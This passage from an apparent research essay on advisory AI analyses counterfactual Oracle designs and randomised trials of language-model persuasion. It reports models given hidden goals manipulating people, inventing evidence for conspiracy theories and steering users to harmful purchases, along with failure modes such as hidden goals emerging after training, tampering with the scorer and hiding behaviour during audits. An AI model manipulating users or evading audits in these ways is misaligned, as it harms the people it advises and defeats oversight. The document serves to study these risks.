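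For a system that only answers questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the incentive with a design they call the counterfactual Oracle. It works like this:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a share price in three months.
2. The Oracle writes an answer.
3. A random event, with a small probability, decides whether to erase the answer.
4. If the answer survives, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it.
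5. If the event erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

Write *F* for the true value, *o* for the answer and *I* for a variable that is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The reward is

Reward = I × S(F, o)

*S* is a proper scoring rule, which means the best answer is the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(F − o)². If *F* has mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected score is −v − (m − o)², which is highest when *o* equals *m*.

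If ε is the probability of erasure, the expected reward is ε × E[S(F, o) | erased]. The reward is fixed at zero if anybody reads the answer. If nobody reads it, the answer can't affect the world, so *F* can't depend on it. The Oracle therefore does best to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer, and it gains no reward by persuading someone to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw its forecast. If people saw it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, which nobody saw. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not.

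A company that would make 6 without a forecast shows what the design achieves. The counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6, and when people read this the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for being right about forecasts that people read would look for one that comes true, which means solving

o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o

The solution is 10.5, a forecast that would be perfectly accurate and would raise the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual Oracle's forecast is wrong and raises the profit by 1.8. The design removes the reward for steering and, in this case, most of the steering, but the profit still shifts by 30 per cent.

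The shift that remains is often the reason for asking. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask an Oracle about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. In Hudson's intensive-care example, an Oracle rewarded for accurate predictions that doctors read would predict a 70 per cent risk, and the patients would go without extra care. A counterfactual Oracle would predict 90 per cent, so the doctors would give the care and the risk would fall to 20 per cent. The 90 per cent prediction causes the larger shift, though the counterfactual Oracle didn't choose it for its effect.

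The design has practical drawbacks. If it erases one answer in 100, people lose those answers and the Oracle learns only from those questions. Someone must also carry on as usual after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if researchers test the treatment in the erased cases too, since otherwise the automatic system has nothing to compare the answer with.

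Two other papers restate the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The payoff depends only on the copy where the answer goes unread, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through the real world to the payoff. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the model the system uses for planning. People then receive every answer, but there are no real unread answers to check the system's forecasts against.

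### Whether the answer gets round the recipient's reasoning

The other version of the view examines how an answer changes someone's mind, whatever the adviser stood to gain. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the recipient able to weigh them. Manipulation, which includes deception, deliberately bypasses or weakens the recipient's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

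They also separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the recipient does as a result, such as attacking someone. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages her autonomy or her ability to think clearly. Manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm.

In the courtroom, the believed lie causes both kinds of harm, since it deceives the judge and lowers her payoff by 0.4. If the adviser lied only about guilty defendants, every verdict he changed would be correct, and his answers would score as high as truthful ones on measures of benefit. He would still have manipulated her on this definition if he chose those defendants by luck, knowing nothing about their guilt.

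Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A company testing a model before release can observe the model's messages but not yet any such harm. If manipulative messages reliably changed people's minds, counting them would also give early warning of the effects.

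### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it does. They ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India).

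Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third of them, the control group, read arguments on cards. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers also told it to use specific manipulative techniques in half of the chats, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half.

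Participants then had chances to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus of about $3. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a real $1 on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

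The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person began on the side opposite the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the person began on the goal's side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the goal's end of the scale. They reported each result as an odds ratio. In the finance studies, 153 people in the control group flipped and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. When the model was told to manipulate, 327 flipped and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. Dividing the second odds by the first, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

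The table gives the odds ratios against the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference from the cards.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
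| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
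| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model affected beliefs more than actions. In the finance studies, the share of people whose beliefs flipped was 35 per cent with the cards and 65 per cent with the model told to manipulate, while the share who staked their bonus was 52 per cent with the cards and 62 per cent with that model. In the health studies, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive.

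The cards were one-sided too, so the odds ratios measure how much more a conversation influences people than a biased written source does. Because the funds and supplements didn't exist, nobody can say whether a participant who changed her mind chose better or worse. Akbulut and colleagues measured these changes and used them as a stand-in for outcome harm.

To measure the process, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy chats, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attacks on an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of messages from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent from the model given only a goal. Yet the model told to manipulate did not change significantly more beliefs or actions in the policy studies. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed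 significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes.

People whose chats contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Those whose chats contained attacks on an out-group, or attempts to make them doubt sources around them, were more likely to do so. These are correlations, and they are not corrected for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

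The cue counts are also uncertain. On clear examples the automatic judge agreed with experts 95 per cent of the time, but on difficult ones it matched ordinary raters only 57 per cent of the time. On a small sample of the difficult ones, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and with the ordinary raters no more than chance. Such errors would make any real link between cues and persuasion look weaker, so the experiment doesn't show that there is no link.

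Recipients rated the two versions similarly. In the policy studies, people gave the model told to manipulate 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other model 4.25. They rated the model told to manipulate as slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, donate or pay.

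Counting cues is therefore a poor predictor of how far people will move, at least with the present detector. But for someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself, the difference between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent matters even where the higher rate changed no more minds.

### Honest answers can still do harm

Suppose an analyst truthfully reports that a bank couldn't repay all its depositors at once, which is true of almost every bank. Depositors panic, the bank fails, and thousands of people lose their savings. The analyst gained nothing from the panic and used no trick, so he did nothing wrong under either version of the view.

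Defenders can accept this, since El-Sayed and colleagues already allow that rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. They argue that an adviser who isn't aiming at harm will rarely give the worst answers. But the number of such answers also depends on how many questions the adviser answers. If one answer in a million is disastrous and an AI answers 100 million questions, it will give about 100 disastrous answers without aiming at any of them. A counterfactual Oracle has no reason to avoid disastrous answers, because its reward is zero whenever anybody reads its answer. So a good motive makes harm less likely but doesn't limit how severe it can be.

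### Training for accuracy can still teach steering

The self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 is perfectly accurate, so training a system to be accurate doesn't by itself prevent steering. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that training only on historical records, which the system can't have influenced, doesn't rule out steering either, because several rules fit those records equally well. "Forecast what will happen" and "forecast what would happen if nobody read this" give the same answer for every event before the system existed. Once people start to read its forecasts, the first rule gives 10.5 and the second gives 6.

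Random erasure does distinguish between them, because the system learns from current cases in which nobody read the answer. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives a further advantage. The system doesn't know in advance which answers the random event will erase, so it can't behave well on those and badly on the rest, and the erased answers are a fair sample of all its answers.

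A fair sample can still miss rare events. If the system gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000 and randomly erases one answer in 100, a million questions will produce about 100 harmful answers, and people will read about 99 of them.

The post also lists ways the design could fail. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than its reward for the present question, such as success on later questions, and that behaves as intended until it has an opportunity to pursue that other goal. The system might also predict that a hostile group will one day control its rewards, and give answers that help that group. One commenter objected that a capable system might corrupt the automatic scorer, since the scorer is a physical machine. The reply was that corrupting a sealed program that only measures the distance between two numbers should be much harder than influencing a person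 who reads the answer. This seems right, but the design's safety then depends on its engineering as well as its incentives.

### Erasing one Oracle's answer leaves the others

The design assumes that erasing an answer removes its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this assumption fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. The first Oracle's best answer then describes a world in which people read the second Oracle's forecast.

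The same thing can happen by accident if several companies run their own Oracles. The example of the company that makes 6 without a forecast shows how badly this could go. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual Oracle and each erases one forecast in 100, independently. When one forecast disappears, the public nearly always still reads the other. Each Oracle therefore learns from profits that the other has raised. If both learn in the same way, their forecasts settle where

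o = 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6

which gives about 10.4. This is almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, though neither Oracle earns anything for influencing the public. The firms could prevent it by using the same random event, so that both forecasts disappear together, but this would require cooperation between competitors, and it would fail if a third firm stayed out.

### Checking an adviser's reasons from outside

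The strongest practical objection is that outsiders can't observe an adviser's reasons. The campers received the same message from the forecaster and the thief. An auditor who has only an adviser's answers may be in the same position, and asking the adviser won't help, because a dishonest one will lie.

If the adviser is an AI, the auditor may be able to inspect how the developer trained it. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows in a diagram follow directly from design choices. The auditor can check, for example, whether a chatbot earns a reward when users buy something. She then knows what the training encouraged, but not what the system learned.

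She can also vary the adviser's stake while keeping the facts the same. If the prosecutor earned his payoff from just verdicts, he would order an investigation that revealed the whole truth, and if he earned it from acquittals, he would order none. His choice depends on his payoff, which shows that he chooses an investigation for its effect on the verdict. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same question several times and change only which product has a sponsor. If the recommendation changes with the sponsor, product quality can't be the reason. This method fails if the system detects the test and keeps its answers constant during it.

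## What trials of AI advice show about benefit and change

An auditor who can't see an adviser's reasons can still measure the effects of his answers. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different advice by chance, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the advice. Four recent randomised trials have tested conversations between people and language models. They give some evidence on whether the benefit of an AI's advice can differ from the shift it causes, and on whether the size of the shift shows if the AI informed people or misled them.

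### How many people follow the advice

The largest trial of everyday advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships. Most then discussed a problem of their own for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, in eight groups that differed in the model's instructions. A ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned and reported whether they had followed it.

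Among people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6 per cent said that they had followed its advice. In the control group, who had discussed hobbies, 59.5 per cent said the same, because GPT-4o gives plenty of advice about hobbies too. The shift is the difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval 10 to 22), not the full 75.6 per cent.

The 75.6 per cent counts everyone who did what the model suggested, including any who would have done it anyway. Suppose the model advises 100 people to go to bed earlier, 60 of them had already decided to, and 75 do so, including those 60. The advice changed only 15 decisions. Comparing the rate with that of people who never spoke to the chatbot doesn't help, because they can't follow advice they never received. Their rate would be zero by definition, and the difference would be 75.6 points even if the advice had changed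 nothing.

The 16-point shift is in the share of people who reported following a chatbot's advice. The two groups got advice about different things, so the trial can't show how many more people went to bed earlier or applied for a new job. The true change in what people did could be smaller than 16 points if the advice about problems often matched what people already intended to do. It could be larger if the right comparison is with no conversation at all, since the hobby chats may also have changed behaviour. To measure it, researchers would have to record the same actions in both groups.

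One comparison within the trial comes closer to this, because everyone in it had discussed a problem. When the model had personal details about the participant, such as age and answers to questionnaires, the share who reported following its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, with an interval for the increase from just above zero to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues note that commercial chatbots may remember many conversations with a user, so the effect of personal details could be larger in ordinary use.

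### Whether following it helped

Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the second session the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so they found no lasting difference.

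People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't, by 0.11 at the second session. Among people given advice about their hobbies, the difference was larger, at 0.17. These differences don't show that following advice helps, because someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial measured both change and benefit, and found a 16-point shift in reported following of the advice but no lasting gain in well-being. This resembles the prosecutor's report, which influenced the judge without helping her, but the evidence is weaker than the resemblance suggests. Well-being over a few weeks is a crude measure of benefit. Someone who saw a doctor about a sore knee because of the conversation might be no happier three weeks later but still be glad of the advice in a year. The trial also compared the advice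 with another friendly conversation rather than with no conversation. Finally, the researchers used a filter to replace potentially harmful messages before anyone read them. These were rare (0.09 per cent of the model's messages), but the trial could not measure the harm they might have done.

### Moving people the same distance in opposite directions

Researchers can more easily tell whether advice helped when the question has a right answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. They then exchanged messages, usually four or five each, with a language model that the researchers had told to argue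 for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Conversations in favour of the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and conversations against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the sizes of these effects could be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so when the case for a theory raised someone's belief, it nearly always moved them towards a falsehood.

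This experiment measured the shift in belief, but scoring beliefs for accuracy gives a rough measure of benefit. Suppose someone starts at 55, close to the average, her theory is false, and she loses the square of her error, like the forecaster in the discussion of valid measures. The average conversation against the theory moves her to 42.9 and improves her score by 0.118. The average conversation in favour moves her to 68.6 and worsens her score by 0.168. The two shifts are nearly the same size, but the second has a negative benefit.

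Every group had a persuasive conversation, so Costello and colleagues rely on earlier experiments of the same kind, in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Those results make each person's first rating a reasonable baseline here.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found a similar pattern in choices. Their 233 participants considered imaginary problems. Some had to make purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to handle emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. One harmful tracker was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget.

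Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant tried to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions in which participants changed their preferred option. The last column is the sum of the other two.

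| Decision and assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Switched either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 60.0% |
| Purchases: hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| Purchases: hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 64.0% |
| Emotional: neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| Emotional: hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 54.0% |
| Emotional: hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 54.5% |

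For purchases, people changed their minds about as often with the neutral assistant as with the manipulative ones, but they ended up with different choices. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in purchases (35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden goal), which would make the total switching rates almost identical, at 67.5 and 67.6 per cent. For emotional problems, the manipulative assistants caused about 13 percentage points more switching overall.

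Because the researchers had decided which option was best, this trial measured both the value of the advice and the change it caused. In purchase decisions, the assistant with a hidden goal raised the rate of harmful switches by 33 percentage points compared with the neutral assistant (27 using the abstract's figures) and cut the rate of switches to the best option by 26. Giving the assistant a list of tactics as well added little. Explicit instructions to manipulate also added little to a hidden goal in Google DeepMind's experiments on policy.

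The trial has limits. Participants chose for made-up people with imaginary needs and budgets, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. It also takes more judgment to decide which response to a quarrel is best than which tracker fits a budget. Nobody chose without an assistant, so we can't tell whether the neutral assistant was better than none. More than a quarter of the purchase decisions made with the neutral assistant's help moved to a harmful option.

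### Whether weak arguments move people less

A large shift in a recipient's view could still be a modest sign of good advice, because people who notice a poor justification give it less weight. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this, an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

But a misleading argument doesn't have to look poor. The second experiment by Costello and colleagues used the ordinary version of GPT-4o with 814 people, and the results were close to those of the first. Belief rose by 11.9 points after conversations in favour of the theory and fell by 12.9 after conversations against it. In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Conversations in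 favour then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while conversations against still lowered it by 11.0.

Most of this change came from what the model said, not from people resisting falsehood. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue in favour, it kept 64 per cent of the effect it had without the instruction. So the instruction narrowed what the model said, but didn't make recipients any better at judging it.

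Accurate claims can also mislead. Costello and colleagues found that, in their first experiment, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by 10.7 points. They describe the technique as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context. The prosecutor does something similar when he commissions a slanted test and reports the result honestly.

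The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models and again gave them permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. The other three complied in most cases. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7 per cent of its supporting claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1 per cent false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6 per cent false. Of these three, the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most, though with only three models this might be a coincidence.

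Very large changes, however, were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case in favour. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer models. If equal numbers of people had each kind of conversation, about 70 per cent of those who moved that far would have heard the case against their theory (16 ÷ 23). A very large change is therefore a weak sign, at least on this subject, that the adviser was arguing for the truth.

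### What recipients thought of their advisers

In the first conspiracy experiment, people's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to whether it had helped them. Those who heard the misleading AI, which argued for a conspiracy theory, said that it had given them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and stronger arguments (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) than those who heard the AI argue against one. They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by more. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because participants had picked theories they found half credible, so the AI that argued in favour was agreeing with them, while the other had to contradict them.

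This result may not hold generally. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher when the model argued against the theories. It is safer to conclude that ratings don't reliably identify a misleading adviser than to conclude that people prefer one.

Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues were a little more perceptive about purchases than about emotional problems. For purchases, 97.5 per cent found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.8 per cent for the assistant with a hidden goal and 78.9 per cent for the one that also had tactics. Of the people who talked to this last assistant, 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For emotional problems, 87.1 per cent found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.4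 per cent for the one with a hidden goal, and few people mentioned any suspicion.

### Convincing advice and an unchanged average

People can also rate advice highly when it seems to change nothing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 in a real lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisers.

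In a trial of advice on charitable giving, participants rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisers (5.01 compared with 3.45), and as more trustworthy and more rational. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial measured whether advice changed how much real money people gave, but not whether the advice benefited them, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

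The lack of a significant difference does not show that the AI had no effect. The published test implies that the AI's effect on donations, compared with no advice, was between a fall of about £10, a third of the usual donation, and a rise of about £1. Maier and colleagues also calculated that the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the AI had no effect as under their alternative hypothesis, which is weak support for no effect.

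The conversations suggest that a convincing adviser might have little effect if it mostly agrees with people, since agreement may please them without changing their decisions much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It affirmed what the participant was planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

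The human comparison is imperfect because only 64 per cent of those who talked to a person believed that they had, although the researchers had promised that there was no deception. The main results did not change when the researchers looked only at those who believed it.

### What an unchanged average can hide

Participants in both advice groups stated a preference before their conversation, so we can measure how much each person changed. Most changed their donation by less than £50, but five changed it by more. In the AI group, two people cut their donations by £96 and £73. In the group with human advisers, two people cut theirs by £97 and £56, and a third raised theirs by £72.

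These last three changes add up to £225, ignoring direction, but because one was an increase and two were decreases, together they lowered the average of their group of 150 by only 54 pence. An average donation can therefore stay almost the same while some people change their minds completely.

In a more extreme hypothetical case, 100 people would each give half of their prize without advice. After talking to an adviser, 50 of them give everything and 50 give nothing. The average donation is the same, although the adviser changed what every person gave. The shift detects this change because it compares the whole distribution of donations, not just the average, and it equals 1, its largest possible value.

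There is some evidence that this didn't happen in the donation experiment. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly £24 in all three groups, so the advice doesn't seem to have pushed people towards the extremes. But as with the coin-tossing judge, the overall distribution would also stay the same if an adviser persuaded 20 generous people to keep their money and 20 selfish people to give theirs away.

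The five large changes don't prove that the advice influenced those five people either. The first preference was not binding, so someone might have offered £97 when it cost nothing and reconsidered when the decision was real. Participants without an adviser gave only one answer, so the trial doesn't show how often people change their minds this much without a conversation.

### What a trial can say about one person

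Advice changes a person's decision if she would have decided differently without it, but a trial shows only what she decided with the advice or what she decided without it. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect on a group, because the decisions of people without advice indicate what the people with advice would have done on average. They don't show what any particular person with advice would have done without it.

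A trial with a yes-or-no outcome can still set limits on how many people the advice affected. Let p₁ be the share of people who say yes with the advice and p₀ the share who say yes without it. Then

| p₁ − p₀ | ≤ share of people whose answer changed ≤ min( p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀ )

The lower limit is the shift. The upper limit supposes that as many people as possible changed in each direction.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the share of people who reported following advice was 0.756 after discussing a problem (p₁) and 0.595 after discussing a hobby (p₀). The choice of conversation therefore changed the reports of between 16 and 65 per cent of people. At the upper end, 40.5 per cent would report following advice only after discussing a problem, and 24.4 per cent only after discussing a hobby. That seems unlikely, but p₁ and p₀ alone can't rule it out. If we assume, on grounds from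 outside the trial, that discussing a problem never made anyone less likely to report following advice, the figure is 16 per cent.

The same calculation applies to a single person who says that she followed the advice. The chance that she would not have said so after a chat about her hobby is at least 0.161 ÷ 0.756, or 21 per cent, and at most 0.405 ÷ 0.756, or 54 per cent. The two rates alone cannot narrow this range. A court trying to establish whether a chatbot's advice caused a man to leave his job would similarly have a range of probabilities, because it could not observe what he would have done if he had never asked.

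Similar overall results can hide different effects on individuals, and this matters most for harm. In every group of the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6 to 8 per cent of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the second session. They found no difference between the groups, which is reassuring about the overall rate. But if the rate is 7 per cent with either conversation, the conversation about a problem might have harmed nobody, or it might have harmed up to 7 per cent of people and protected an equal number who would otherwise have got worse.

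Researchers can narrow the range by comparing people who are alike. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to predict how much each participant's belief depended on which side the AI took. The predicted gap between hearing one side and hearing the other was 17.5 points in the least responsive quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most responsive quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, and frequent AI users were harder to move. These predictions are still averages over similar people.

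A person's own earlier answer is the closest thing to the answer she would have given without the advice, provided that her answer would otherwise have stayed the same. One participant in the second conspiracy experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10 after another copy of the model corrected the false claims in a second conversation. People rarely change such a rating by 50 points within minutes for no reason, so the first conversation almost certainly caused the rise. This reasoning is much weaker for the donations, where people may have changed their minds simply because the decision became real.

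If a person makes the same kind of decision many times, researchers could also choose at random which of those decisions she gets advice on. A radiologist who reads 1,000 scans this way could learn how often an AI changes her diagnoses. This method doesn't work for a choice that someone makes only once, such as whether to have an operation.

### What the answers rest on

The table lists what each trial measured. It includes only the first experiment for Costello and colleagues, and only the purchases for Sabour and colleagues.

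| Trial | Model | Shift | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reported following: +16 points | Well-being: no lasting difference |
| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4o without safeguards | Belief: +13.6 or −12.1 points | Accuracy of belief: worse or better |
| Sabour and colleagues | GPT-4o | Harmful switches: +27 to +33 points | Switches to the best option: −26 points |
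| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | Average donation: −£4.60, not significant | Not measured |

How much an AI's advice changes people doesn't always match how much it benefits them. The best evidence comes from the two trials in which researchers told the AI to mislead people, because in those trials we know which answers were right. They show what happens with a bad adviser, but not how often ordinary chatbots are bad advisers. In the one trial that tested ordinary advice and measured its benefit, the change brought no lasting benefit, but the measure was crude.

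An auditor can't tell from the size of a shift whether the adviser informed people or misled them. In the trials on conspiracy theories, the model moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them, on average, unless something restricted what it would say. The auditor also needs to know which way people moved and what is true, and once she knows both, she is already measuring the benefit.

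All of this evidence comes from beliefs, reports, imaginary purchases and a small chance of winning £97, which stand in for the decisions that matter. The fourth conspiracy experiment shows how much a stand-in can differ from the decision it represents. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. After conversations in favour, it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was quite statistically significant, although both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

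If people are more careful when a decision has consequences, these trials overstate the influence of misleading advice. But Luettgau and colleagues found little sign of such caution. People reported following advice more than 60 per cent of the time even for advice that GPT-4o itself rated as high-stakes, such as advice about a career move. This finding is a correlation based on people's own reports of what they did. To settle the matter, researchers would need a trial in which people make a consequential decision, both groups face the same options, and someone later finds out which option was right.

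## Which quantity a safety argument about an advisory AI needs

A trial can show how an adviser's answers affected its participants. But a developer who calls an advisory AI safe is making a claim about answers nobody has read yet, and has to decide which quantity that claim depends on.

### The argument from limited value

The argument has five steps:

1. The AI takes no action except to answer questions, so it can affect the world only through what its recipients decide.
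2. An answer changes a recipient's decision only by giving her information.
3. The information in any answer is worth little to her.
4. So no answer can change much of what happens.
5. So the AI is safe.

Step 4 fails even when steps 1 to 3 are all true. The prosecutor's slanted investigation affects the world only through the judge, and it gives her only an accurate report of a test result. That report is worth exactly 0 to her, yet it raises the probability of conviction from 0 to 0.6 and sends 30 innocent people to prison for every 100 defendants.

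The benefit depends on how much the recipient has at stake, but the shift doesn't. Suppose the judge cares only about a fee of £1 for each just verdict. The whole truth about a case is then worth 30 pence to her. If the fee falls to a penny, the truth is worth only 0.3 pence. Her verdicts stay the same, because multiplying all her payoffs by the same number doesn't change which verdict is best for her, and the defendants' sentences don't get any shorter. So it doesn't help to strengthen step 3 by assuming that even the best possible answer would be worth little to her.

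The argument may seem convincing partly because people read the inequality between shift and benefit backwards. A tiny shift guarantees a tiny benefit, but a large shift can also produce a tiny benefit.

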